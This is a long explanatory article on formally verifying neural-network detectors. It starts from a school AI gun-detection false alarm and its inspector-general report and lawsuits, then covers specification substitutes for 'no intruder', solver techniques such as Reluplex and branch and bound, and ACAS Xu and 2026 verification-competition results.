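Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints and published a report in November 2025, which The Banner quotes. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators said zooming in on a phone screen "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking with the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

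School officials told the investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but the investigators could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. The investigators also found that schools lose control over the alert notifications once the police are involved, as WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports. There is then no reliable way to get a cancellation to the officers on the road.

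The investigators also wrote in the report that the perceived threat came from the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle", while he held an item that extended slightly beyond his fingers. This corrected the popular account that the software mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Omnilert's spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

The investigators found no evidence of racial bias and noted that the software detects objects and does not take race into account. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part and has questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. It is relevant that the software doesn't take race into account, but determining whether its alerts are biased would require comparing how often it raises false alerts about different groups of students. That comparison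 wouldn't answer Davis's question about the principal.

Matthews cites the report's figures that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent on to schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 flags reached the schools, and fewer than four required notifying the police.

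Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. We therefore can't conclude that the software mistakes something else for a gun 99% of the time, and such an alert may be useful even if nobody calls the police. The figures also exclude any guns that the software never flagged, and we can't tell from them whether the 96% included a real gun. They also don't include how often someone reported a cancelled alert to the police, which is the number that matters most for the property above.

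Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed at Kenwood because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. This may well be true, even though the procedure as a whole failed. The school system responded that the report "affirms the information we provided" after its own review. It accepted the recommendations to reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The schools retrained all administrators in November 2025 and told them to take any concerns directly to senior safety officials.

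Training makes a call about a cancelled alert less likely, but the counterexample remains possible in the model. Sending alerts to fewer people removes some of the ways it can happen. An interlock, which blocks an action until a condition holds, could remove the counterexample entirely. For example, the precinct could confirm an alert's status with the safety department before sending anyone.

One argument against making the block absolute is that the reviewers could cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who looked again and called the police might then save lives. The school system could let the principal ask for a second review, or treat a call about something a person has seen firsthand as separate from the alert. Either exception would have to be written into the property, and as with any exception, people might come to rely on it too often.

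### The lawsuits

Four students sued on November 17, 2026, in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, which the students' lawyers maintain. No court has yet ruled on the allegations that follow.

The complaint describes eight officers running toward the students, several with guns drawn. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), drawing on the complaint, says the officers handcuffed and searched all four students and had not seen the cancellation. The students also allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage. They accuse Omnilert of negligence, and *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection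 mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that school officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The schools did have a protocol, which they published eight days after the incident, so the dispute will probably be about whether it was adequate and whether staff knew it.

The complaint cites the inspector general for its claim that more than 99% of the schools' alerts were false positives. That claim goes further than the inspector general's finding, which was about how many alerts required notifying the police.

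According to the complaint, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If most alerts that reached the schools had similar scores, and those scores were accurate probabilities, about nine in ten of the alerts would have shown a gun. But fewer than 1% needed the police, which is hard to reconcile with that rate. Either most alerts had much lower scores or the score is not a probability in the ordinary sense. In both cases, a principal who read "90%" on a phone could easily have taken it too seriously.

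The students want damages and a court order that would bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detection or comparable systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Most of these procedures concern the decision rule rather than the classifier.

A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert in May 2026 over the opposite error, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the attacker's handgun before he fired. Those allegations are also unproven. If Omnilert raised its threshold to prevent another false alarm like Kenwood's, misses like the one alleged in Nashville would become more likely. Ensuring that a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert would not have this effect, because it leaves the threshold unchanged.

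## Defining "no intruder" for a program that sees only numbers

R2 follows from R1 only with the link "not P implies not D". While the classifier read two numbers, an engineer could at least write down a region of readings and prove the link for it. But many detectors read whole pictures. Suppose the owner replaces the yard's classifier with a larger network, f, that reads 10,000 brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The link becomes:

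*For all pictures x, if x shows nobody, then f(x) is at most 0.6.*

A verifier can work with the second half, because f is only arithmetic. But no one can write "x shows nobody" as conditions on 10,000 brightness values. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) points out that any grid of values is technically an image, but few grids make sense and no one can describe which ones do. A formula that picked out the pictures with people in them would also make f unnecessary, because engineers could use the formula as the detector and skip the machine learning, as Xie and colleagues observe about stop signs.

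The mismatch affects most systems with cameras. Zheng and colleagues note that safety requirements are about objects and their locations, not about pixels. Researchers therefore replace P with a substitute that a verifier can handle and prove the property for that, so what the proof means depends on the substitute.

### Small changes to recorded pictures

The owner can start with a picture taken when the yard was certainly empty. The engineer then tries to prove that f stays at or below 0.6 on every picture in which each brightness value is within a small amount, ε (epsilon), of the recorded one. Most research on verifying image networks has studied properties of this kind, called local robustness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still use one as their example of a competition task in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The task consists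 of a classifier of handwritten digits, one image, a limit on the changes to it and a time limit.

A proof covers infinitely many pictures, but they all look nearly the same as the recorded one. If a cloud's shadow crosses the yard tomorrow, the picture will probably fall outside the region. Raising ε makes the region larger, but the region can then include pictures of intruders. Suppose that at night the fence has a brightness of 0.10 and a burglar in dark clothes has 0.13. With ε at 0.05, the region around the empty picture includes a picture with the burglar in it, so the property requires f to output "no intruder" for that picture too.

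Engineers can check a system against realistic changes to an image instead of arbitrary ones. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) checked vision systems against rotation, blurring, lighting changes and similar transformations. An image can be rotated by infinitely many angles, but pixels take only whole-number values, so many angles give the same picture. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels and rotations of up to two degrees either way, at most 95,496 angles need testing. The method only needs to run the system, so it worked even on commercial services whose networks are secret. Across 15 systems and 12 properties, it verified an average of about 31.7% of the test images.

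Each of these proofs still concerns one recorded image. Pei and colleagues call a system globally safe if it passes for every possible input, but to apply that definition to the yard, someone would again have to specify which inputs show nobody there.

### A second network inside the property

Xie and colleagues' solution is to let another neural network recognize the condition. For a car, they would train a network g only to recognize stop signs, and then require that if g says "yes", the driving network f must output "decelerate". They call g a specification network. In the yard, g would be a separate person detector:

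*For all pictures x, if g(x) is "nobody", then f(x) is at most 0.6.*

Both halves are now arithmetic, so a verifier can search for a picture that breaks the rule.

If the verifier proves the rule, f can raise a false alarm only on pictures where g also wrongly detects a person, so the false alarm rate of f in this yard can't exceed that of g. But the rule also requires f not to raise an alarm when g misses someone, so f will miss every intruder that g misses. The stop-sign rule has the opposite effect, because a car that satisfies it brakes for every sign that g recognizes and every billboard that g mistakes for a sign.

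In their 2022 experiment, Xie and colleagues used handwritten digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign. They checked three properties:

- If g recognizes a certain digit or sign, f gives the same answer.
- If an image resembles the training data, f classifies it with high confidence.
- Two networks give nearly the same output on every image.

A range of thresholds and five differently trained versions of each network brought the total to 2,200 checks. The networks were tiny. For the first property, the traffic-sign classifier read images of 16 by 16 pixels and had 36 units between input and output, and its specification network had 15.

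Every traffic-sign network satisfied the first property, which accounts for 50 of the 2,200 checks. Of the rest, one check on the digits timed out after 30 minutes, and all the others ended with a counterexample.

Xie and colleagues attribute the many failures to not having trained the networks to satisfy the properties. They believe that the traffic-sign networks passed because the images had such low resolution. But those networks might also have passed because a specification network never recognized its sign, in which case the property would require nothing of f and any f would pass. Xie and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the specification networks, so we can't rule this out, though an engineer could check by running g on some labelled pictures of the sign. Their main aim was to show that an existing verifier, Marabou, could handle such properties after modest changes, and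 they did.

The paper's Theorem 1 contains a slip that could mislead someone implementing the method. It states that a network satisfies a property if and only if the property's negation is satisfiable, but the last word should be "unsatisfiable". If the negation is satisfiable, some input makes it true, and that input is a counterexample to the property. The paper gives the condition correctly where it explains the method.

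"All pictures" also includes a vast number that no camera would take. When Xie and colleagues checked the confidence property without its condition about resembling the training data, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The condition uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which usually does badly on unfamiliar input. With the condition, the counterexamples they show look like digits. The yard's owner could add the same condition, so that the rule covers only pictures that resemble what the camera normally records. But a picture with a spider on the lens is unfamiliar too, so the proof would not cover it.

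Until recently, the verifiers' common input language could not express a rule with two networks. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of the language allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Engineers had to merge their networks into a single file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. Version 2.0 allows several networks and gives access to their inner layers. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came in the new format, and the tools could read most of them.

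Problem size is a harder limit. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that methods like Xie and colleagues', which give the whole problem to a solver, don't scale to large networks and detailed images.

### Reading the condition from the classifier's own layers

One way to reduce the work is to leave the pixels out of the proof. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng et al., 2019) does this for a network from Audi that takes a picture of the road and outputs the next point for the car to steer toward. By its last few layers, the network has reduced the picture to a fairly short list of numbers. Cheng and colleagues train a small classifier, which they call an input property characterizer, to predict from those numbers whether the picture has a given property, such as a road that bends to the right. The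 verifier then searches for late-layer values that the characterizer classifies as a right bend but that make the network steer left.

If the verifier had to allow every value that any grid of pixels could produce, it would always find counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic pictures. So Cheng and colleagues record the range of each late-layer value over the training pictures and prove the property only within those ranges. These ranges were often still too loose, so the researchers also had to record the differences between neighbouring values. On the road, a monitor warns when a value leaves its range, because the proof no longer applies.

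Using pictures from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on such a bend, and they suspect the network itself is at fault.

Both results assume that the characterizer is always right. If it sometimes outputs "no" for a road that does bend right, the proof doesn't cover those pictures, and only a statistical guarantee is left. For some questions, such as whether there are vehicles in the next lane, the characterizer was barely more accurate than random guessing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a network's late layers discarding information that its output doesn't need.

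An intruder detector's late layers should contain information about people, so a characterizer for "nobody" would probably do better than that. But it can only use the information f keeps. If the early layers turn a crouching person into the same numbers as an empty yard, the characterizer can't distinguish them.

### Starting from the scene instead of the picture

A simulator makes it possible to state P exactly. It takes a list of settings, such as the time of day, the weather and the number of people in the scene, and draws the picture. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose putting the simulator inside the property. For the yard, this gives:

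*For all settings s with no people, f(simulator(s)) is at most 0.6.*

The number of people is one of the simulator's settings, so nobody has to judge from a picture whether the yard is empty. A proof would cover every picture the simulator can draw with that number set to zero, including those no one has looked at. It would not cover anything the simulator leaves out. If the designers never thought of foxes, for example, the proof would not cover pictures of a real yard with a fox in it.

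The verifier also needs at least part of the simulator's code in logical form. Girard-Satabin and colleagues demonstrated the idea only on a toy driving problem.

A learned image generator is easier to include because it is a neural network too. In *Generate and Verify* (2020), the verifier searches over descriptions of a scene, and the generator turns any counterexample into the exact picture on which the system fails. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) represent "the image indicates a right turn" as a flat-sided region in the space of numbers that the generator turns into images.

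But those numbers may have no clear meaning. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, make this criticism of generative adversarial networks (GANs), a common type of generator. A GAN varies its pictures using random noise, so an engineer can't tell which weather or lighting a proof for "noise between −0.8 and 0.8" covers. Akinwande and colleagues train a generator, which they call a stochastic world model, that varies its pictures only by changing a few physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of those values corresponds to a range of real conditions.

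Their main test uses a simulated car that must brake before it reaches an obstacle. They divide the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell passes if the car stops in time from every starting distance and speed in the cell, no matter which pictures the generator produces along the way.

| Generator | Passed | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grayscale, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
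| GAN, grayscale, new verifier | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, color, new verifier | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The improvement in the second row comes from the verification procedure alone, because the generator is the same. In the third row, the researchers had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the undecided cells. They also replaced the original benchmark's distance-estimating network, whose design is much harder to verify, with a simpler one. The color world model has about 29,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 3.86 million in the corresponding GAN, and its pictures are closer to held-out frames.

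But those frames are 32 by 32 pixels and come from a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) instead derives its generator from the geometry of how a camera forms an image, and so gets guaranteed limits on the error in an object's estimated position. This approach looks more promising for objects of known shape than for people, whose shape varies with clothing.

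### Similarity to an example or a phrase

Some networks, called encoders, turn a picture into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, does this for pictures and text together, so that a photo of a truck ends up close to the phrase "a photo of a truck". Closeness here usually means cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

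The value is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The yard's owner could define "nobody" to mean that the picture's embedding is more similar to the embedding of "an empty yard" than to that of "a person in a yard".

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use such comparisons in properties like "if the classifier outputs 'truck', the picture is closer to 'wheels' than to 'wings'". Because running CLIP's image encoder inside the proof would be far too slow, they fit a simple map from the classifier's late-layer values to CLIP's embeddings and run the proof on the last layer alone. Each check took at most a few seconds. They note that a proof is sound only for the meaning that the map and CLIP give to the words.

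*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models like CLIP themselves, and certifies their answers under changes in meaning rather than changes to pixels. It explicitly assumes that cosine similarity measures how strongly a picture shows something. The proof can't establish whether this holds for "nobody in the yard", so it has to be measured.

Reference pictures can replace words. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat a condition as true when the current picture's embedding lies within a set distance of at least one reference. The owner would supply photos of the empty yard and could then use the condition in temporal formulas like those for R1. The monitor evaluates each picture as it arrives, so it does not prove in advance that a requirement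 will hold.

The distance limit has to be set using labelled data. In a simulated driving task, a monitor with a balanced limit recognized 83% of the moments when the car was at its goal, and 87% of its reports that the car was there were right. With a looser limit, it recognized 93% of those moments, but only 79% of its reports were right. In the yard, a looser limit would likewise let the monitor recognize more of the empty pictures, but it would also accept more pictures with someone in them. On recordings of real robots, the monitor got the order of events right in four of five episodes and failed in the one where the encoder's outputs for different stages of the task were too similar. The encoder's outputs may also be very similar for an empty yard and a yard with someone crouching at the far fence.

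### When the stand-in makes the same mistakes

Specification networks, characterizers and embeddings are all trained, so they make mistakes too. The most serious objection is that they may make the same mistakes as the classifier. The check then passes because both networks give the same wrong answer.

This can happen even with the yard's original two-number classifier. Suppose the stand-in, g, outputs "person" when warmth exceeds 0.5 and "nobody" otherwise. The engineer wants to prove that the score never exceeds 0.6 when g outputs "nobody". Once motion is greater than warmth, more motion can't raise the score, because the second unit grows at least as fast as the first. With warmth at most 0.5, the score is therefore highest when both numbers are 0.5, where it equals 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is below 0.6, so the property holds for every reading.

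The classifier still makes both of its old errors. It raises a false alarm for the dog, which has warmth 0.6, and the property allows this because g also outputs "person". It misses the crouching person, who has warmth 0.4, and the property even requires this because g outputs "nobody".

Mangal and colleagues found the same effect in a real classifier, which mistook a picture of a plane for a ship. CLIP correctly identified the plane when given the picture itself, but its answer was also "ship" when it was based on the classifier's late-layer values, passed through the map. A characterizer has the same weakness because it also depends on the classifier's representation of the picture. Zheng and colleagues warn that an error in turning perception into symbols can invalidate all the reasoning that follows, even if the output is in the correct format.

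In reply, Xie and colleagues propose training the specification network on different data, and preferably giving it a different design. This should help, because if the two networks' errors are unrelated, a faulty classifier will usually fail the check, and the counterexample will show the fault. A pass is then good evidence. But separate training can't make the errors entirely unrelated, because some pictures are hard for any network. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that images altered to fool one network can often fool others, even ones trained on different data. The owner can get some idea of how often the networks share errors by running both on labelled recordings and counting the pictures that both get wrong.

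Xie and colleagues also suggest that a regulator, or a certification body such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks. An independent body could test one network far more thoroughly than each alarm company could test its own, and the companies would have no say in what counts as "nobody". But every alarm that provably follows the reference would miss the same intruders, so a burglar who found a way past the reference network could get past all of them. It would be safer to use the reference only to limit false alarms, and to test separately for missed intruders on recordings of real people.

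### The substitutes compared

| Substitute for "no intruder" | What a proof covers | How it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to a picture of the empty yard | Pictures almost identical to the recorded one | Leaves out most empty-yard pictures, and may include an intruder if the limit is too loose | Pei and colleagues |
| Specification network | Every picture that the second network labels "nobody" | The second network may share the classifier's errors, or may never output "nobody" | Xie and colleagues |
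| Characterizer on the late layers | Late-layer values within the recorded ranges that the characterizer labels "nobody" | Can't recover anything the classifier has discarded | Cheng and colleagues |
| Simulator or learned generator | Every picture it can produce from settings with no people | The real camera may record things it never produces | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Similarity in an embedding space | Embeddings close enough to a phrase or reference picture | Closeness may not match what people mean by "nobody" | Mangal and colleagues |

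## Proving the property for a trained network

Whichever substitute an engineer chooses for "no intruder", the verifier gets a property of the same form: for every input in some region, the score stays at or below the threshold. To prove it, the verifier has to rule out every counterexample, which takes three steps:

1. Fix the input region by setting limits on the inputs.
2. Negate the property, so that "every input scores at most the threshold" becomes "some input scores more than the threshold".
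3. Ask a solver whether any input in the region satisfies the negation.

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no input violates the property, so the property holds. If it returns "satisfiable", it has found an input that violates the property, and the engineer can check this counterexample by running the network on it. If the solver reaches its time limit before returning either answer, the engineer still doesn't know whether the property holds.

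### A small network worked by hand

Suppose the owner goes back to the classifier that reads two numbers and retrains it on recordings of people in thick coats, who move a lot but show little warmth. In the old network, motion without warmth lowered the score. In the new one, it raises the score a little (the numbers are again invented):

h₁ = ReLU(m + w − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(m − w)

score = h₁ + 0.5·h₂

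A score above 0.3 counts as a detection. In recordings of the empty yard, motion stays between 0 and 0.4 and warmth between 0 and 0.3, so these limits define the region. The solver checks whether any reading in the region scores above 0.3.

The simplest approach is to work out the range of each quantity in turn, which gives interval bounds. The total m + w − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The difference m − w lies between −0.3 and 0.4, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. The score is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. This bound is correct but neither proves nor disproves the property, because 0.4 is above the threshold. The bound is too loose because it adds two maximums that can't occur together. h₁ reaches 0.2 only when warmth is 0.3, and h₂ reaches 0.4 only when warmth is 0.

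We can get an exact answer by splitting the problem into cases according to which units are on and which are off. A unit is on if its total is positive, and the ReLU then leaves that total unchanged. Otherwise the unit is off and outputs zero. Within each case, the score is a linear formula, so its maximum is easy to find.

| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for the score | Highest score | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
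| off | off | 0 | 0 | any reading in this case |
| off | on | 0.5m − 0.5w | 0.2 | m = 0.4, w = 0 |
| on | on | 1.5m + 0.5w − 0.5 | 0.25 | m = 0.4, w = 0.3 |
| on | off | m + w − 0.5 | 0.1 | m = 0.3, w = 0.3 |

No reading in the region scores more than 0.25, so the negation is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

If wind can raise motion in the empty yard to 0.5, the property no longer holds. At motion 0.5 and warmth 0.3, h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 0.2, so the score is 0.4 and the solver returns a counterexample. The proof for calm nights is still correct, but it doesn't cover windy nights. The formula for the case with both units on also shows that, with warmth at 0.3, the score passes 0.3 and the property fails once motion exceeds about 0.43. In a larger network, an engineer could approximate this limit by running the verifier repeatedly and halving the uncertain range each time.

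### From four cases to thousands of units

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) turns the search for a counterexample into a constraint-solving problem. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, to handle ReLUs. The solver stores two values for each unit, one before the ReLU and one after, and temporarily allows pairs that don't satisfy the ReLU function while it searches for a solution.

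In the windy yard, for example, the solver might start with motion and warmth at 0 but set h₁ to 0.3 and h₂ to 0.2, which gives a score of 0.4. Those readings would make both units zero, so the solver has to change the readings. For h₁ to be 0.3, m + w must be 0.8. For h₂ to be 0.2, m − w must be 0.2. Motion must therefore be 0.5 and warmth 0.3. Both values are allowed, so the solver has found the counterexample without splitting into cases. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

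The researchers compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about aircraft networks. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. With a limit of four hours per question, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and CVC4 and Z3 answered none. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a successor, the verifier Marabou, which began as a re-implementation of Reluplex. Xie and colleagues adapted Marabou for specification networks.

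In mixed-integer programming, an extra variable b, which can only be 0 or 1, represents whether a unit is off or on. If z is the unit's total before the ReLU, h is its output and M is a very large number, the constraints are:

h ≥ 0

z ≤ M·b and h ≤ M·b

−M·(1 − b) ≤ z − h ≤ M·(1 − b)

When b is 1, the last line forces h to equal z. When b is 0, the other two force h to be zero and z to be zero or less. An off-the-shelf optimizer can then search over the inputs and the values of b together. Katz and colleagues tried this with the commercial optimizer Gurobi, which answered three of the eight questions in one second each and ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that it was fast when it didn't need to split into cases and timed out whenever it did.

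The strongest current verifiers compute better bounds and split only where the bounds are too loose, a method called branch and bound. Interval bounds lose the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same warmth. Linear bounds keep it by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For h₁, the line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of its range, −0.5 and 0.2. The lines for the calm yard give:

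h₁ ≤ (2/7)(m + w)

h₂ ≤ (4/7)(m − w + 0.3)

score ≤ (4/7)m + 0.086 ≤ 0.314

Warmth cancels out when we add h₁ and half of h₂. The new bound of 0.314 is much closer to the true maximum of 0.25 but still slightly too high, so the verifier splits on h₁. If h₁ is off, the score is at most 0.2. If h₁ is on, motion plus warmth must be at least 0.5, so motion is at least 0.2 and warmth at least 0.1. This narrows m − w to between −0.1 and 0.3. A new line for h₂ over this narrower range lowers the bound to 0.275, which completes the proof without splitting on h₂.

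The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way on a graphics processor. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the α method optimizes the bounds and the β method adds the consequences of each split to them. A unit that lowers the score needs a line below its ReLU. That line can have several slopes, so the choice matters. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also passes its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the units. If we cut the calm yard's region into five rectangles, even interval bounds are enough for a proof:

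| Motion | Warmth | Bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.175 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.15 to 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.225 to 0.3 | 0.2875 |

Splitting the input ranges works well with two or five inputs. For a picture of 10,000 brightness values, halving the range of each value would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pieces. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

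### Why some proofs take so long

A verifier only needs to split on undecided units, whose totals can be positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others. With n undecided units, there may be as many as 2ⁿ cases. The yard's two units give four cases, but 300 could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The number of undecided units depends on the region as well as the network. If motion in the yard never exceeded 0.2, motion plus warmth would never exceed 0.5. The first unit would then always be off, leaving only two cases. A larger region makes a proof more useful, but it usually leaves more units undecided.

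Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In each puzzle, the task is to choose yes or no for a set of variables so that every clause, such as "a or b or c", is true. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, one ReLU is enough to compute the clause:

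1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its variables is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results, and the solver looks for an input that makes the sum equal to the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

Most real problems are easier than the worst case. In their experiments with aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

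One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains both original networks and versions rewritten to be harder to check. The rewriting program, ReluSplitter, keeps a network's outputs the same but increases the number of undecided units. α,β-CROWN proved all 96 of the benchmark's properties that hold, while SuperSimple, a basic tool that computes linear bounds but never splits, proved 28.

### When the intruder is another aircraft

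The standard test problem for neural network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large to fit comfortably in certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that take up less than three megabytes in total.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs:

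- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The system chooses which network to use based on two other quantities: its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The chosen network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Four of them are weak or strong turns to the left or right. The fifth, "clear of conflict", means the aircraft can keep its course.

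Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 requires a turn when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft, and both are moving fast. In that situation, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether.

Property 6 requires "clear of conflict", the advisory to do nothing, to have the lowest score whenever the intruder is 12,000 to 62,000 feet away and at least 40 degrees to either side of the aircraft's nose. This is stronger than the property described earlier, which only required that score to stay below 1,500. Reluplex proved property 6 for the one network tested, but it took 50 hours and about 548,000 splits. The proof probably took this much computation largely because property 6 covers a much larger region than property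 3.

The paper describes property 6 in words as "If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC" (clear of conflict). But the formula also requires the intruder's heading to be within about 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the aircraft's own. The proof doesn't cover an equally distant intruder on any other heading, so an engineer who read only the description would think Reluplex had proved far more than it did.

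Some properties apply to many networks, so there were 171 checks in all:

| Answer | Checks | Which properties |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 130 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and one network for property 2 |
| Counterexample | 36 | 35 networks for property 2, and property 8 |
| Timeout | 5 | 4 networks for property 1, and property 7 |

The 166 answers took about ten days of computing. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 failures of this property because the networks are designed to favor repeating their previous advice. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

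These results apply to single pieces of advice, so a network can pass these checks and still fail in a closed loop. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so numerical errors could invalidate its proofs.

### The 2026 verifier competition

Researchers now use the ACAS Xu networks as a warm-up. The 2026 competition ran properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on a single network, for a total of 186 checks, each limited to 116 seconds. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all of them. Property 1 held in the four previously unfinished cases, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7 in less than half a second. PyRAT proved property 6 in about ten seconds. Hardware has improved since 2017 and these tools ran on graphics processors, but that alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 50 hours to ten seconds.

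The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 tasks. α,β-CROWN won by proving the property or finding a counterexample in 3,164 tasks (94%).

Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no incorrect answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

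The 94% is somewhat flattering, because nearly a third of the tasks came from a single benchmark with very small networks for classifying sentences. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. Its results also varied widely between benchmarks:

| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
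| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Photo classifiers (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, yet α,β-CROWN solved every task on it. Some of those tasks allow only one pixel to change, so the input region is tiny. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and their tasks were chosen to exclude easy ones.

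Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. We should be cautious about this result because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Most tasks with known counterexamples had also been left out, so the organizers could easily have missed a false proof.

No tool proved the property for any traffic sign task. α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the tasks, all by finding counterexamples, so most of the failures are due to the networks rather than the verifiers.

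A network for the yard's 10,000-value pictures would be well within the sizes in the table. But most of the image tasks allow only very small changes to a recorded picture. In the transformer tasks, each brightness value can change by at most 1/255 of its full range. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 tasks in another benchmark, which covers movements of an indoor camera, for example by a hundredth of a millimeter. Wind could easily move a camera on a fence by more than that.

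### Networks that are easier to check

Engineers can also make proofs easier by changing the network. One method, certified training, trains a network to produce outputs that a verifier can bound tightly. The competition included networks trained this way to classify small photos into ten categories. One classified 83.5% of test photos correctly, and for 66.0% of the photos, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stayed correct when every brightness value changed by up to 2/255. Training for larger changes greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

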